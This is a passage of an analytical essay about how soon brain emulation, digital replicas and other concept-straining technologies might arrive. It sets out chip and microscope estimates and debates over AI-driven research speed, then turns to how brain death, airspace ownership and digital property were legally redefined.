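1. **Learning the rules, 3 to 12 months.** Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. At best the AI needs two batches, to work out the rules and then to check them.
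2. **Testing on mice, 2 to 4 months.** Someone has to scan at least one mouse brain, run the emulation and compare it with the mouse's behaviour. Each failure costs weeks or months.
3. **Scanning a person, 2 to 4 months.** The tissue needs several weeks of chemical preparation however many machines are available.

The steps have to happen in order, because a mouse test means little before the rules exist, and nobody should destroy a human brain with a method that has failed on mice. The shortest estimates for the steps add up to seven months and the longest to twenty. The author calls a total of about six months very optimistic and thinks more than a year is more realistic.

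Even the slow version assumes an enormous effort. The author estimates that scanning one human would take 16,000 microscopes a year, even if the microscopes were better than today's. Finishing in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000. The world makes a few hundred research microscopes of this general type a year. A superintelligent AI could presumably organise the factories, but somebody would have to be willing to spend around $10 billion to get an upload quickly.

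The weakest part of the argument is the claim that no AI will find a fundamentally better way to scan. The author points out that the information is spread through more than a litre of tissue in details 15 nanometres wide, and that no known signal could carry that much information out of a living brain without harming it, but admits to not having tried very hard to think of alternatives. If a better method exists, the third step could shrink, though the cells in the first step would grow no faster. The AI could save time there too by simulating the chemistry of a synapse instead of waiting for real neurons, but with present methods a simulated measurement costs at least a thousand times as much as an experimental one.

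On these estimates, the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s at the earliest without AGI, and perhaps decades later. If AGI comes when djbinder expects and somebody pays for a crash programme, the first emulation could come in the 2030s. Today's assistants will have no uploaded users in either case, but a will written this year could easily still be in force in the 2030s.

### How many emulations could run?

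The number of emulations depends on the supply of computer chips. The memo measures that supply in H100s, an Nvidia chip that AI companies use in large numbers, and estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of them.

This estimate starts from a fairly detailed model of the brain's 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second takes about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second, which would require about 200,000 H100s. Nearly all of that work is wasted, because a neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second and most synapses are inactive between signals. Software that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it would cut the total work by a factor of perhaps 10 to 50.

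Memory then becomes the limit. The computer has to keep the state of every synapse at hand, whether or not it is active. That takes about 3.5 petabytes, and one H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

$$\frac{3.5 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}}{8 \times 10^{10}\ \text{bytes per chip}} \approx 44{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

This is roughly the top of the range. The central figure of 20,000 applies if the model can leave out enough weak synapses to fit into about two petabytes, and the figure of 10,000 applies if it can fit into about one. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such cuts, so the top of the range currently has the best support. The calculation comes from an appendix that the author left mostly to Anthropic's AI model Claude. Schons gives a similar figure of 20,000 processors for a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons, but the memo draws on the survey that Schons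 led, so the two figures aren't independent.

If $C$ is the number of chips in the world, $s$ the share of them that run emulations and $k$ the number that each emulation needs, the number of emulations is

$$N = \frac{s \times C}{k}$$

The memo takes $C$ from a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. One per cent of these is 400,000 chips, enough for 20 emulations.

| Chips per emulation | Emulations on 1% of the chips | Emulations on all the chips | Chips needed for a million emulations |
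|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 4,000 | 250 times the whole stock |
| 20,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 500 times the whole stock |
| 40,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 times the whole stock |

Even if every AI chip in the world ran only emulations, there would be 2,000 emulations, or one for every four million living people. If there were never more than that, almost every user of an assistant would still use "me" in the ordinary way.

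An emulation's work would also cost far more than a person's. At $2 an hour for each chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. An emulation might run at up to five times human speed, which would bring the price of an hour's work down to $8,000. A senior professional charges about $200. AI would be cheaper still, and by assumption it could already do the work. Belkin (2026) argues in *Lena, or the road not taken* that there is unlikely ever to be an economic demand for simulated brains, because AI systems already do many of the jobs done by uploaded people in stories where companies exploit them as cheap labour.

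### What could raise the number?

In the forecast behind the memo, the stock of chips rises from 18 million at the end of 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.4 times a year. If that rate continued, the whole stock could run a million emulations after about seven years, and 1% of it could do so after about thirteen, around 2039. If the stock grew only 1.5 times a year, this would take about 15 and 27 years. So a shortage of chips would keep the number of emulations tiny if uploading followed an early AGI, but it might not limit the number much if the first emulation came in the late 2040s.

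More chips would not provide more scans, though. Every new person needs a scan, and at 16,000 microscope-years each, scanning a million people over ten years would take 1.6 billion microscopes. If the microscopes became a thousand times faster, it would still take 1.6 million. A second emulation of someone already scanned needs only chips, so the early emulations could be of just a few people, some of them copied many times. Copying, which causes more trouble for the concept of "me" than a single upload does, might then be common among emulations almost from the start, while very few people had been uploaded.

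Emulations that need less computation would increase the number of people who could be run much more than growth in chips would. One way to reduce the computation is distillation, in which engineers train a smaller neural network to imitate a larger system. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about $10^{15}$ operations a second might be enough to do what a human brain does. One H100 chip can do about that many in the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use. If one chip could run one distilled person, the 40 million chips in the memo's forecast could run 40 million people, and 1% of those chips could run 400,000.

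Carlsmith's estimate is for the computing power needed to do a brain's tasks, but being a particular person may take more. In the memo, djbinder guesses that engineers could distil an emulation's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable price, but doubts that they could capture how someone's beliefs and memories develop over years. They might have to run the full emulation for years to collect the training data. Because this form of distillation starts from a full emulation, it could make uploads cheap but couldn't make the first one arrive sooner.

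A more radical proposal would avoid most of the neuroscience. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests filling a mouse laboratory with cameras and sensors, training a neural network until it controls a digital mouse the way the real mouse controls its body, and later training a second network to predict such a model from a brain scan. Applied to people, the first stage would produce something close to a digital replica, which is an AI imitation of a particular person built from recordings or writings, without a brain scan. Replicas are far cheaper to make than emulations, but they share the diary model's weakness, because a person's behaviour reveals only a small part of what they remember.

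Nobody knows how much accuracy an upload can lose before it stops being useful, or stops being the same person. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader is hopeful because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or add noise, and brains evolved to cope with noise too. Another replies that networks tolerate small, independent errors, but a missing chemical signal would cause the same error everywhere at once, as LSD does, and a tiny dose of LSD can transform a person's experience. The second argument seems stronger for uploading a particular person, because an emulation could pass every short test and still drift away from the original over months.

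### Who would choose a destructive scan?

Some people would want to be uploaded in order to survive, and the price of an hour's labour would not matter to them. The argument from cost leaves them out because it assumes that people would make emulations for the work they do. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) describes technologists who are working on ways to keep a mind going after death, from freezing brains in liquid nitrogen to uploading memories. If uploading worked, the very rich could pay for it early. At $40,000 an hour, running an emulation continuously would cost about $350 million a year, while running it for one day each year would cost about $1 million a year plus storage.

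Most living users would have a strong reason to refuse. The scan would destroy a healthy brain, and more than half of the philosophers who answered the 2020 PhilPapers question thought uploading is death. Even someone confident that they could survive uploading in principle would have to trust the technology, because the original brain could not be restored if something went wrong. djbinder thinks slightly wrong rules for how synapses change could affect an emulation as long-term drug use affects a brain, and might leave the uploaded person "effectively drunk or insane".

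These reasons matter much less to someone who is about to die. A patient with a few weeks to live gives up little by agreeing to a scan after death, even if the chance of success is small. Tens of millions of people die every year, so the destructive scan would not by itself keep uploading rare forever. It would mostly limit uploading to the end of life, and the number of dying people who could have it would depend on the price.

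Such a patient wouldn't have to wait for the technology either, because preserving a brain is much easier than emulating one. Someone could pay for preservation now and leave the scan to a later generation with cheaper microscopes and chips. Preserved brains could therefore accumulate for decades before the first emulation runs, along with their owners' instructions for what to do with their money in the meantime.

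## Would AI make concept-breaking technology arrive quickly?

The wait for those preserved brains would depend partly on how much AI speeds up research in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade. If such a decade had started in 1925, people would have walked on the moon in mid-1929, and physicists would have gone from discovering nuclear fission to testing an atomic bomb in about 200 days. People would have thought and argued no faster than before, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to living through the whole century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

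Even at that speed, most new technology would not break people's concepts. Jet aircraft, penicillin and solar power all arrived in the century after 1925, and none of them made anyone doubt who they were or whether they were alive. The answer depends on whether the acceleration would reach the technologies that copy minds, imitate people or change what people want.

### Counting researchers that are software

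MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to make the same contribution. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI's effort grows much faster because AI companies keep adding chips and because each chip can run more copies of a system. In early 2025 the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5 times a year. The cost of running a system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. (A million tokens of text from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and a better model could produce them for about four cents less than three years later.) Together these give

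$$2.5 \times 10 = 25\ \text{times as many AI researchers each year}$$

Growing 25-fold a year is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the human rate of 4%. This compares growth rates, so it doesn't measure how much AI contributes now. But if AI systems could do the whole job and started with the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, at that rate they would overtake the world's roughly ten million human researchers in under three years.

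Until AI systems can do almost all of a researcher's thinking, extra copies can only do more of the tasks they are already good at, and people still limit how fast the rest gets done. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades and could reach it well within one.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easy discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress in that time. (The match with the earlier 600 is a coincidence.) A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If human research effort grew 4% a year, it would be about 50 times larger after a century. Doing each year's research in about five weeks would take at least ten times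 as many researchers, bringing the total to at least 500 times today's effort.

Their conservative scenario easily passes that threshold. It assumes that AI companies have run out of electricity for larger training runs, and that there is no software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the improved AI then improves it further. They think such a loop has roughly an even chance of driving accelerating progress. Even without one, AI research effort would grow fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which their model converts into more than 300 years of progress.

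The model includes only the thinking part of research, though, and research also needs laboratories, equipment and time for experiments to finish. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in effort from about 1,000 times to 10,000 times. Their conservative scenario still exceeds this higher requirement a thousandfold. But if the limit is how long experiments take, more thinking won't remove it, so raising the requirement tenfold may be the wrong kind of correction.

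They have several replies. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best possible experiments, reuse existing data, and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories. And their claim is about average progress, so there could be a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none, provided that mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on theory or simulation advanced fast enough. This last reply supports their general argument but makes it less relevant to uploading. A century's worth of progress in mathematics and software wouldn't bring Ana's brain scan any closer unless some of it also sped up the work on tissue.

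### Inventing things and making them

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a technology explosion as a large and lasting rise in the rate of technological progress, and an industrial explosion as a similar rise in the rate of economic growth. An industrial explosion would begin when AI and robots could replace nearly all skilled human labour, including the work of building more robots, factories and power stations. At present, companies that buy more machines eventually run short of people to work with them, but once robots can do that work, industry can keep doubling.

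The industrial explosion would probably start later and more gradually. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were very clumsy and that people would have to help build the first good ones. They think output could then double every few years or even every few months.

New technology makes a strange case possible, but the case usually becomes common only with large-scale industrial production. A million brain emulations would need about 500 times the world's forecast stock of AI chips at the end of 2026. If an industrial explosion doubled the stock every six months, reaching that level would take four and a half years, compared with seven to fifteen at the growth rates considered earlier. So a technology explosion alone could produce a few famous uploads without affecting how almost everyone else uses the word "me".

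### Which changes would strain concepts?

MacAskill and Moorhouse list "grand challenges" that such a decade would bring. How people handle these developments would strongly affect how well the future goes. Many of them are frightening but conceptually simple. The words "kill" and "rule" keep their ordinary meanings when a swarm of armed drones kills people or a dictator rules with an army of loyal robots.

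Digital minds are the clearest exception. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would count as death for a digital being that can branch into diverging copies and be restored from an earlier version. They also ask how to weigh the interests of thousands of nearly identical copies, and whether each should have a vote. Copying Ana raised the same problems, but copying an AI system doesn't require a scanner because it is software from the start.

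These puzzles are mostly about the deaths and votes of AI systems, but they also affect people whose wishes concern those systems. Suppose Ben tells his assistant never to let his AI companion die. The company that runs the companion then replaces its model with a newer one and transfers all its memories of Ben. Ben may feel both that his companion has survived and that a different AI now has its memories. If he still can't decide between these views after thinking it over, his instruction has broken down, even though his own identity was never in doubt.

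Some of the other challenges would make it less clear what counts as "my own decision". MacAskill and Moorhouse expect strong commercial demand for AI that persuades people, and they imagine neuroscience that would let religious believers make it much harder for themselves, or their children, to lose their faith. A man who altered his brain in this way would in one sense have chosen his later certainty, but he would also have made it hard for himself to choose otherwise. They also expect demand for convincing imitations of dead relatives, which would make the meaning of phrases such as "what my mother wants" less clear.

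### The case for slow change

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI's transformative effects will take decades because a technology passes through stages at different speeds. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns the methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider process in which use spreads and people rearrange their work, habits and rules around it. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with language models, then AI code editors, then individuals making simple apps for themselves, and eventually extremely personalised software.

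Progress at one stage doesn't automatically speed up the next. AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis have often failed when hospitals used them. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. According to Prospect, these are two reasons Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades, not months, to transform most fields.

The stages would delay a concept-breaking technology such as an artificial womb. AI might produce a promising design in a week, but a company would then have to build a device that works reliably in a hospital, regulators would have to approve it, hospitals would have to buy it, and parents would have to trust it. Until then, few people would have reason to wonder whether their child, still in the device, had been born.

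In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called AI a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution, so he and MacAskill disagree much more about how fast the change will come than about how large it will eventually be. He said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any single lab achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

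Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a new research organisation to study what slows AI's effects. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they say predictions that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years often ignore organisations, regulation and society. They also criticise people who point to clinical trials as a bottleneck without asking whether testing can become faster, for example by simulating some of it. Successful reforms would shorten the slow stages, so on this view the length of the delay is partly a political choice.

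*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examined a weakness in the argument for the software feedback loop. Some improvements to AI software help only in very large training runs, so past progress may have depended on companies adding chips, and AI that improved only the software might not keep up the pace. Davidson, who writes for the group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay, concluded that the effect is real but probably small. He had to guess how AI companies measure their progress, and he asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.

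Forecasters still disagree widely about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two of them estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil put it at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even a 20% chance is high enough to matter to someone writing a will today.

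### Research speed in 2026

The strongest evidence for fast progress comes from mathematics, where AI has proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, and solved other problems of similar stature. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) describes researchers as both fascinated and uneasy, and suggests that they decide what they want to happen to mathematics rather than ask what will happen to it. These proofs confirm MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation that fields based on reasoning would speed up most. They also show that major research advances can leave ordinary concepts intact, since wills and medical instructions don't depend on how prime numbers are distributed.

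AI development may have sped up too. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text before its later training. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the data for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

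The sevenfold speedup overstates how much faster research is going, because the measure makes the slow period look slower than it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, because most of the progress in those years came from later training and from models that reason. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

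*gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research and a backlog of computing power at once. If so, the fast period is partly a catch-up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of AI capability show no such break in the trend, and that METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

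Despite these doubts, it would be unwise to rely on AI itself staying weak. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. AI experts, the general public and forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had all expected slower progress than actually happened. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this finding, because their prediction of slow change is mainly about what happens after the capability exists.

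AI's results are much less impressive when success can't be checked quickly. Kapoor and colleagues report a test in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The full century-in-a-decade argument depends on AI that can do this kind of work. The result may soon be out of date, and STABL plans to repeat the test with improved models.

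For science as a whole, the best evidence is a survey of 637 scientists in Codreanu, Imas and colleagues' *AI in Science* (2026). On average, they said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that means doing 40 hours of work in 33, or working about 1.2 times as fast. A century of progress in a decade would be ten times as fast. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, so the average gain across all scientists could be smaller still.

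In the survey, about 44% of the scientists also said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall contrasts a mathematical proof, which people can check against formal rules, with a prediction about a protein, which someone has to test in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built fully virtual automated laboratories, says the real-world experiments people can automate are mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

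Scientists' use of AI fits this pattern. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Of the scientists they surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who sign up for a ChatGPT research plan are likely to be optimistic.

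MacAskill and Moorhouse could still be right, because their prediction is about the years after AI can replace researchers, and the surveys describe AI that only helps them. But the bottleneck has already moved to the laboratory, and it will probably get tighter when there are a thousand times as many ideas to test.

### Software first, tissue later

The effect of such a bottleneck depends on how much of a project consists of waiting. Let $w$ be the share of a technology's development time that goes on waiting for physical things, such as cells, patients or deliveries, and suppose AI makes the rest of the work $s$ times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

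$$\frac{1}{w + (1 - w)/s}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes the thinking 1,000 times faster. If a company building digital replicas spends 5% of its time waiting, it would go about 20 times as fast. If a company building an artificial womb spends 60% of its time waiting, it would go only about 1.7 times as fast. A project that spends a fraction $w$ of its time waiting can't go more than $1/w$ times as fast, however clever the AI becomes. So a project that spends more than a tenth of its time waiting can't go ten times as fast unless someone shortens the waiting too.

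MacAskill and Moorhouse would reply that AI will shorten it by running many experiments at once and choosing ones that are less likely to fail. That is plausible for much of the 60%. But a full pregnancy in an artificial womb would still take about nine months, and cautious parents would want to know how the first children were doing at age five.

The table sorts the technologies by what has to happen before each can arrive. The order is an inference, and the dates would depend on which side is right about AI.

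| Technology | Words it strains | What it needs besides better software | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that seem to have minds and run in many copies | "person", "die", "one vote" | Chips | Early |
| Digital replicas of particular people | "my mother", "what she wants" | Recordings or writings | Early |
| AI that is better than any person at persuading | "my own decision" | Very little | Early |
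| Social robots | "alive" | Cheap, dextrous bodies and factories | Middle |
| Artificial wombs | "birth", "mother" | Animal tests, human trials, years of follow-up | Late |
| Drugs or implants that reshape preferences | "my own wishes", "consent" | Neuroscience, trials, sometimes surgery | Late |
| Brain emulation | "me", "die", "my wife" | Tissue, microscopes and a great many chips | Late |

Uploading, the standard example of concept breakdown, is one of the late technologies. The early ones mostly make words for other beings and for free choice harder to apply, while a user's own "me" and "die" remain fairly clear until someone can scan a brain. So showing that uploading is remote doesn't show that concept breakdown in general is remote.

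The stages in Narayanan and Kapoor's account also delay the early group less. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new device, but a grieving son can download a replica of his mother in a minute, without asking a hospital, an employer or a regulator. Their argument still applies to organisations that might treat the replica as having authority. A bank won't take instructions from the replica just because the son does, and courts may not give it any standing for a long time.

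Technology that arrives early won't necessarily break concepts either. Many people may have no trouble with a replica of their dead mother, because they know that the program imitates her and that "what she wants" means what she wanted when she was alive. An emulation would be harder to dismiss as an imitation, because it would have her memories as well as her manner of speaking. So the technologies that come first may break concepts for a smaller share of their users than emulation would, though they could have far more users.

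If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right and someone pays for a crash programme, the gap between the groups could be short, with the physical technologies following within a few years. The earlier estimate for a first human emulation was only seven to twenty months after superintelligent AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the gap could last for decades. On either view there will be exceptions to the order, since a legislature could ban replicas next year, and a medical device that has already finished most of its trials needs little help from AI. The concept of "my own decision" could come under pressure twice, first from persuasive software and some years later from drugs or implants that directly change preferences.

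## Do people repair concepts as fast as technology breaks them?

Concept repair means giving a broken concept a settled use again, through courts, legislatures, professions or custom. People have managed it before, but when a lot depended on the answer it usually took them decades. If they settled each new question soon after it came up, concept breakdown wouldn't matter much. There is still a good argument that breakdown can't stay common, because a routine case inconveniences many people and gives them a strong reason to settle on a use for the word. For example, once thousands of people own replicas of their dead parents, some bank or court will have to decide whether a replica can sign anything, and after a few such decisions everyone will know the answer.

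### Why no definition is final

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to expect that people will never finish repairing their concepts. He said a word has "open texture" if a case could arise where all the facts and everything speakers have said so far don't settle whether the word applies. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) discusses his example of a man who finds a cat next door, strokes it and hears it purr. If the animal later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back from the dead, past use of "cat" doesn't determine whether it was a cat all along.

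Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People know what makes "tall" vague, so they can make it precise by agreeing on a height. They can't remove open texture this way, because nobody knows what the next doubt will be about.

"Mother" shows how this happens. The word worked well as long as people could assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and, adoption aside, raised it. Fertility clinics can now divide these roles among three women. Shapiro and Roberts think such cases are easy to deal with once they appear. Speakers can decide them one way or the other, give the word two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Some open texture may remain, but the particular case is settled.

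Some philosophers would say that words such as "gold" don't need repair, because speakers use them for whatever kind of stuff scientists find the samples to be. If "death" worked like that, nobody would need to repair it either, because biologists would eventually discover what death is.

### What people are trying to save

Philosophers call the deliberate changing of concepts "conceptual engineering", and many assume that its purpose is improvement. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, argue that repair after a new technology usually aims only to keep concepts working as well as they did before, which they call "adaptation". For example, nobody needed the concept of brain death until ventilators left doctors and families unsure whether some patients were alive. The new concept let them draw the line between life and death again. This made them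 better off than they were during the confusion, but not obviously better off than before ventilators existed.

If this is right, people will probably repair a concept fastest when they agree on what it was for, and slowly when it served two purposes that can no longer both be met. "One person, one vote" would be an example if voters could copy themselves.

Hopster and Löhr also give an example in which a repair could go wrong. Companies selling robots that behave like lovers will benefit if customers call the relationship love, so the industry will probably push for a definition based on behaviour alone. That would quickly give the word a settled use again, but it might not be the use people would have chosen if they had thought about it first.

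Löhr has also asked whether technology changes concepts or only how people apply them. The difference matters for old instructions. Suppose a man wrote in 1950 that his house should go to his sister when he died. If doctors later found a better test for what he meant by "died", the executor should use the new test. If the doctors changed the concept, the will still contains the old one. Löhr advises looking at the network of inferences people draw between concepts, rather than worrying about whether an individual concept is still the same. An executor could take this advice, since the sister needs to know whether people can still infer "the house is hers" from "the doctors have declared him dead".

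### Death after the ventilator

By the 1960s, ventilators could keep some patients with catastrophic brain injuries breathing indefinitely. *Death pluralism* reports that the French doctors Mollaret and Goulon called the condition *coma dépassé*, roughly "beyond coma". According to *What is conceptual disruption?* (Marchiori and Scharp, 2024), these patients were hard to classify because they met two conflicting tests. People counted anyone who couldn't breathe unaided as dead, and anyone whose heart was beating as not dead.

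The first influential answer came in August 1968 from a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anaesthesiologist Henry Beecher. Its members included experts in neurology, law and ethics. The committee listed the signs of a permanently nonfunctioning brain: the patient doesn't respond to anything, doesn't move or breathe spontaneously, and has no brainstem reflexes. In Scientific American's *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer*, the neurologist Ariane Lewis says the committee thought no new statute was needed because the law already left it to doctors to determine death.

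That turned out to be wrong. Lawsuits followed, and President Carter and Congress asked a commission for legal guidance. The result was the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981, a model statute for the states to adopt. It allows doctors to declare death after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Every state accepted it in some form, and according to *Death pluralism*, at least 83 countries now have protocols for declaring brain death.

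All this was for a small number of patients. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* cites an estimate that about 2% of deaths in hospital are brain deaths, while *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death* gives 2.06% of all deaths in the United States. These can hardly both be right. About three million Americans die each year, perhaps a third of them in hospital, so the first figure implies about 20,000 brain deaths a year and the second about 60,000. The lower number is more plausible because almost all these patients are on ventilators in hospital. The two percentages are so similar that someone may have dropped the words "in hospital". If the lower number is right, about one American in 17,000 dies this way each year.

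A small share of cases can still require a general rule. Every hospital with a ventilator needs the rule because nobody knows in advance which patients it will apply to. The rule also determines when heirs inherit, whether a spouse is widowed and when an insurer has to pay. The example supports both sides of the argument about rarity. It shows that people don't wait for a case to become common before they repair a concept, and that a one-in-17,000 event can be worth covering in everyone's medical instructions.

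### A repair that came partly undone

The Act settled what doctors do, but they still disagree about why brain death counts as death. In *A survey of American neurologists about brain death*, Joffe, Anton and colleagues (2012) asked 500 neurologists why, and 218 replied. Twenty-seven percent gave the standard reason, that the body has stopped working as an integrated whole, while 48% gave answers suggesting that a person dies when consciousness is permanently lost. On that view, a patient who can breathe unaided but will never regain consciousness should also count as dead, which the Act doesn't allow.

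A second problem is the phrase "all functions of the entire brain". Some patients who meet the medical criteria still have a working hypothalamus, the part of the brain that helps control hormones. Scientific American reports one expert's view that doctors should test for this to comply with the Act, though no country requires them to.

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, set up a committee to revise the Act and invited more than 100 experts to take part. One question, listed in *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022), was whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". Doctors might be able to restart a heart that stopped five minutes ago, so its stopping isn't yet irreversible, but it is permanent if nobody is going to try.

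The commission paused the work indefinitely in autumn 2023 because it feared that too few states would adopt any new version. *The Enigma of Brain Death* traces the deadlock to a scientific finding. The original Act assumed that a body without a working brain soon dies, but the committee learned that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis. This counts against the idea that "death" works like "gold", because learning what happens in these bodies made people disagree more.

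The disputes continued in 2026. In June the parents of a two-year-old who had nearly drowned sued a Houston hospital to stop it from testing her for brain death (Ma 2026, *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny ...*). In November *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein 2026) described new guidelines for a way of retrieving organs that keeps blood flowing through them. If surgeons restore circulation inside the donor's body, it becomes harder to say that circulation had stopped irreversibly, which was the basis for declaring the donor dead. The technique has reopened the dispute over the circulatory half of the 1981 definition, the older and supposedly simpler half, as Waismann would have predicted.

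Some of these disputes don't come from a broken concept. A Texas legislator who supports the parents called brain death "not settled science", which is a doubt about facts. A family whose religion teaches that life lasts as long as the heartbeat has a settled concept of life that differs from the hospital's. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge, and the two are hard to separate in these cases. New Jersey has a religious exemption. If a patient is known to have objected to brain death on religious grounds, doctors continue treatment until the heart stops. But the same patient could then be legally dead in one state and alive in the next. An assistant that stored the instruction "keep me alive as long as possible" would need to know which state the user was being treated in and which concept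 of life the user had.

### Airspace and digital property

For centuries lawyers repeated a Latin maxim that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it, up to the heavens. This did no harm while nobody could fly, but after the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903, it implied that a pilot crossing a county trespassed on every farm below. In the Air Commerce Act of 1926, Congress gave the public a right to fly through the higher air but did not settle how low a plane could fly.

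The Supreme Court took that up in *United States v. Causby* (1946). Thomas Lee Causby kept chickens near an airfield in North Carolina, and military planes coming in to land passed 83 feet above his property. The noise frightened the chickens into flying into the walls, and about 150 died. The Court held that the old maxim had no place in the modern world. Landowners own as much of the air above their land as they can use with it, and the government must compensate them if its planes fly so low and so often that they directly interfere with that use. The justices did not set a height for this boundary, and small drones, which American rules generally keep below 400 feet, now fly in the airspace the decision left vague.

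Digital assets gave English lawyers a similar problem. Their textbooks divided personal property into things a person can physically possess, such as a bicycle, and rights enforceable in court, such as a debt. Bitcoin, which began in January 2009, is neither. But in December 2019 a High Court judge treated it as property, so that an insurer could try to recover a ransom. The Law Commission then recommended a statute, and Parliament passed the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act in December 2025. Under its main provision, a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither of the old categories. Judges still have to work out which digital things qualify. In August 2024, before the Act passed, the Financial Conduct Authority found that 12% of British adults, about seven million people, already held cryptoassets.

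| Concept | Technology | First influential answer | General rule | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Ventilators, 1950s | Harvard report, 1968 (about 15 years) | Model Act, 1981 (about 25 years) | About 2% of hospital deaths |
| Ownership of the air | Powered flight, 1903 | Air Commerce Act, 1926 (23 years) | *Causby*, 1946 (43 years) | In principle every landowner, in practice a few near airfields |
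| Digital property | Bitcoin, 2009 | High Court ruling, 2019 (11 years) | Act of Parliament, 2025 (17 years) | About 12% of British adults |

These three cases are famous partly because somebody eventually settled them, so they may make repair look more reliable than it is. The starting dates are also debatable, since few Americans had planes overhead in 1903. Two of the three were mainly problems for lawyers. Causby knew he wanted the planes to stop killing his chickens, and someone who left "my bitcoin" to a daughter had a clear wish before any judge had ruled on it. Death is the only case in which the new technology also left many ordinary people unsure of their own concept.

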